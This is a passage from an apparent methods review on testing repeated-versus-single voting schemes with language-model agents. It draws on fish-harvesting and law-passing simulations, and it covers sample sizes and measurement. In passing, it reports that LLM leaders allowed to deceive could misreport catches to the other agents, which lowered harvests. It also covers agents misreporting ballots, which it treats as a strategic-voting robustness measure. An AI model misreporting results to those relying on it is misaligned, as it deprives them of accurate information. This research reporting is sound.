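| Fixed, average of four types | 167.2 | 3.8 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 220.6 | 5.8 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 181.9 | 5.2 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165.1 | 3.2 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 |

The fixed leaders' average is low mainly because it includes competitive leaders, who try to get more than everyone else. Voters rarely supported such candidates and usually preferred ones who cared about the group. A single election would probably have put one of these preferred candidates in charge for all six rounds, and the best fixed leader did much better than the elected ones. The results therefore support letting agents choose a leader more strongly than they support letting them choose again every round.

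The comparison is somewhat unfair to elections because the groups had different members. Groups with elections contained four candidates of various types, who also took fish, while groups with a fixed leader contained only that leader and neutral agents. The best fixed leader also didn't outperform elections in every setting. In groups of 20 using GPT-4.1, one set of groups with elections harvested 207.1 on average, compared with 172.9 under the best fixed leader.

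How well repeated elections work also depends on who reports the results. After each harvest, only the leader saw how much each agent had taken, and it wrote a report for the others. When the instructions allowed agents to deceive each other, the average harvest with elected leaders fell from 178.6 to 167.5. In a vote on the objective, someone other than the principal should therefore publish the figures that voters use to judge it.

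### Passing binding laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents propose laws written as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, move money between agents or expel a member. The simulation first tests each law on a copy of the current situation and shows the agents a preview. If a majority approves the law, it takes effect and applies in every later round. Rehm tested eight language models in five runs each, with up to 12 rounds per run.

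When there was enough fish for everyone, groups with laws reached the end without anyone starving in 30 of 40 runs, compared with 21 of 40 for groups without laws. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. When fish was too scarce to feed everyone, everyone survived to the end in 1 of 40 runs with laws and in none of the 40 without.

Groups without laws also had no votes, so the difference between them and groups with both could come from either. Rehm separated the two in an extra test under scarcity, which let a single agent pass laws without a vote. In that test, 6 of 40 groups survived without starvation, compared with 1 of 40 under majority voting. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that the vote itself helped.

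The wording of the ballot strongly affected the vote. Rehm tested one law that would expel a member, changing only when it took effect and what voters saw. Agents approved it 8.3 per cent of the time when the preview named the member, but 54.7 per cent of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed nobody leaving. Two thirds of the written reasons for approving the delayed version mentioned the expulsion, so most voters knew what they were approving.

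Before a vote on an objective, a designer should test two versions of the ballot, one that lists "maximise total income" alone and one that adds a forecast that agent 3 will lose 2 units. If they produce different winners, the result depends on how the objective is presented as well as on the agents' interests.

Other simulations have repeated votes but no principal that acts on them. In *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (2025), 20 language-model agents write a shared document over 50 events. At each event, one agent proposes a paragraph or votes on one. Rehm also mentions *NomicLaw*, where agents vote on rules that nobody carries out, and *Democracy-in-Silico*, where elections have no enforceable consequences. These simulations can show how agents argue and vote, but not how an objective changes what they earn.

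### A test that separates voting from change

A designer who wants to know whether repeated votes help needs at least four kinds of scheme:

1. The designer fixes the objective.
2. The agents vote once.
3. The agents vote repeatedly, with a different interval in each version.
4. The objective changes at random, as often as it does under repeated voting.

Leaving out the random changes can make the results misleading. Suppose the three agents go through ten rounds. Policy A brings incomes of 12, 6 and 3 in the five rounds when agent 2's trade is good, and 12, 5 and 3 in the five when it is weak. Policy B always brings 8, 5.5 and 5. The principal applies A when its objective is the sum of incomes and B when it is the minimum. If the agents vote in every round and know how agent 2's trade is doing, the sum wins in the good rounds and the minimum wins in the weak ones.

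| Scheme | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designer fixes the sum | 120 | 55 | 30 | 205 |
| One vote, in a good round | 120 | 55 | 30 | 205 |
| One vote, in a weak round | 80 | 55 | 50 | 185 |
| A vote in every round | 100 | 57.5 | 40 | 197.5 |
| A coin toss in every round (average) | 100 | 55 | 40 | 195 |

A vote in every round raises agent 3's income from 30 under the fixed sum to 40, but the coin toss raises it just as much. The only benefit of voting over the coin toss is the 2.5 units that agent 2 gains because the objective changes at the right times.

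A coin toss isn't always a fair comparison, though. If good and weak rounds alternate, the voters change the objective nine times in ten rounds, while a coin changes it only four or five times on average. If each change hurts performance, this difference favors the coin. To avoid this, the designer can record the objectives that voters chose in one run and impose them, in the same order, on another run where agent 2's trade is good and weak at different times. Both runs then have the same number of changes and spend the same time under each objective.

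The table also shows that the result of a single vote depends on when it is held. The designer should therefore compare repeated votes with single votes held at different times, since any one vote may fall in a bad round. The comparison should also use the best fixed objective the designer can find, including mixtures. Otherwise, repeated voting may look good only because the alternative was poor.

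The whole test is worth running once with conditions that never change. If the agents are honest and face the same options each time, repeated votes should give the same result as one vote. Any difference points to a cause other than changing conditions, such as random errors in the ballots or a majority cycle.

### Intervals and the number of runs

Every scheme should run for the same number of steps, and the principal should have the same number of chances to change its rules in each. If agents need about 120 steps to adapt, as the workers in the LLM Economist did, the designer could try voting every 128, 512 and 2,048 steps and check whether the best interval is near the one the earlier formula predicts. A run needs about 20,000 steps to hold ten votes at the longest interval.

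Small samples are unlikely to show which scheme is better. With 40 runs in each group, Rehm could not firmly establish an improvement of 22.5 percentage points. A designer would need about 70 runs per scheme to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, assuming a single comparison at the 5 per cent significance threshold and no matching between runs. Starting each scheme from the same set of initial conditions can reduce this number.

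This quickly becomes slow with language models. With 100 workers, the LLM Economist completes about one step every four seconds, so a run of 20,000 steps takes around 22 hours. A fixed objective, a single vote, three voting intervals and three matching sets of random changes make eight schemes. Running each scheme 70 times would take more than 500 days on one machine at that speed.

A designer should begin with simple programmed agents whose best choices are easy to compute. With these, the designer can check within minutes whether the voting rule, the principal and the measurements work as intended. Language models are worth the cost once only a few promising schemes are left, and the designer should then use more than one model. In the LLM Economist, replacing the small model with GPT-4o raised welfare from 90.0 to 98.2 per cent of the optimum, a larger effect than many voting schemes are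 likely to have.

### What to measure

No single score is enough, because a scheme can raise the total while making one agent much worse off. These measures cover the main risks:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility | Add up all agents' utilities over the whole run | Scoring each round by whatever objective was in force |
| Lowest utility | Find the agent with the least over the whole run | Leaving out agents that left or were expelled |
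| Frequency of change | Count changes in the objective and in the rules separately | Assuming that a new objective always brings new rules |
| Time to settle | Count the steps from a change until utilities stop rising or falling | Ignoring cases that never settle |
| Gain from misreporting | Compare an agent's utility with honest ballots and with the best false ballots found | Concluding that no lie pays because a short search found none |

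Rehm's experiment shows why it matters which members a test counts. Its main measure is whether a group reaches the last round without anyone starving, and an expelled member doesn't count as starved. When Rehm let the agents reason at greater length under scarcity, 11 of 40 groups succeeded by this measure, but all 11 had reduced their membership. A designer who tracked the lowest utility among all the original members would have seen a much worse result.

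Misreporting is the hardest item to measure. The designer can run the simulation with honest ballots, then repeat it from the same starting point while one agent searches for ballots that raise its utility. The search has to cover several rounds, because an agent may accept a loss now to win a later vote. The designer should repeat the search for every agent, since those near the middle often have less to gain than those at the extremes.

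Before trusting the search on more complicated rules, the designer should test it on rules with known answers. For a single vote on a weight, where voters have single-peaked preferences, the search should find that a voter can gain by exaggerating if the rule takes the mean of the votes, but can't gain by lying if it takes the median.

### What simulated voters can't show about people

If the voters in the real system will be software agents, a simulation can test the same programs with the same instructions, but the results may not carry over to newer models. Faulkner and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now more than a year old, and recommend repeating the study with any model someone plans to use.

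Drawing conclusions about people is much harder. *FlockVote* (2025), which simulates US presidential elections, argues that agents that can reason are more realistic than ones that follow a few fixed rules, and cites earlier work in which simulations of 1,000 people closely reproduced their survey answers. But answering a survey is different from deciding how to vote after losing five times in a row, so accurate survey answers don't guarantee accurate voting behaviour.

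In many simulations, the designer also writes the voters' preferences. The instructions for one worker in the LLM Economist describe an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. If this worker votes for lower taxes, the vote is not evidence about real entrepreneurs. The simulation is still useful for studying what happens when voters with such views interact.

Small changes to the instructions can matter more than the situation being simulated. In a simulated fish shortage, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would expel them. With one added sentence about duty to the community, 91 per cent voted for it, compared with 2.5 per cent when the sentence was about self-interest instead. The designer's choice of sentence could therefore produce almost any answer about whether voters will make sacrifices.

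Memory is a particular problem for repeated votes. *Too Human to Model* (2025) points out that, without special measures, language-model agents are likely to ignore what they discussed in earlier years, so the designer has to store past events and tell the agents to use them. Whether voters punish a principal for a broken promise may then depend on how the designer set up their memory, and such reactions heavily affect any comparison between one vote and repeated votes.

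A hundred simulated voters may also behave more like one person voting a hundred times than like a hundred people. All the workers in the LLM Economist use the same model, so they can all misunderstand a ballot in the same way. In a real electorate, different people's mistakes partly cancel out. Adding more copies of the model makes the vote look more precise but doesn't correct a shared error.

Simulations are least able to show whether people will accept the result. Korecki and colleagues concede that a simulation can't measure the social effects of letting drivers vote, though they expect voting to increase engagement and trust. But a driver who loses every vote could just as easily trust the system less. A trial with real money, in which some groups of people vote once and others vote repeatedly, would test this better. It would also show whether people who lose a vote keep working under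 the objective they opposed.
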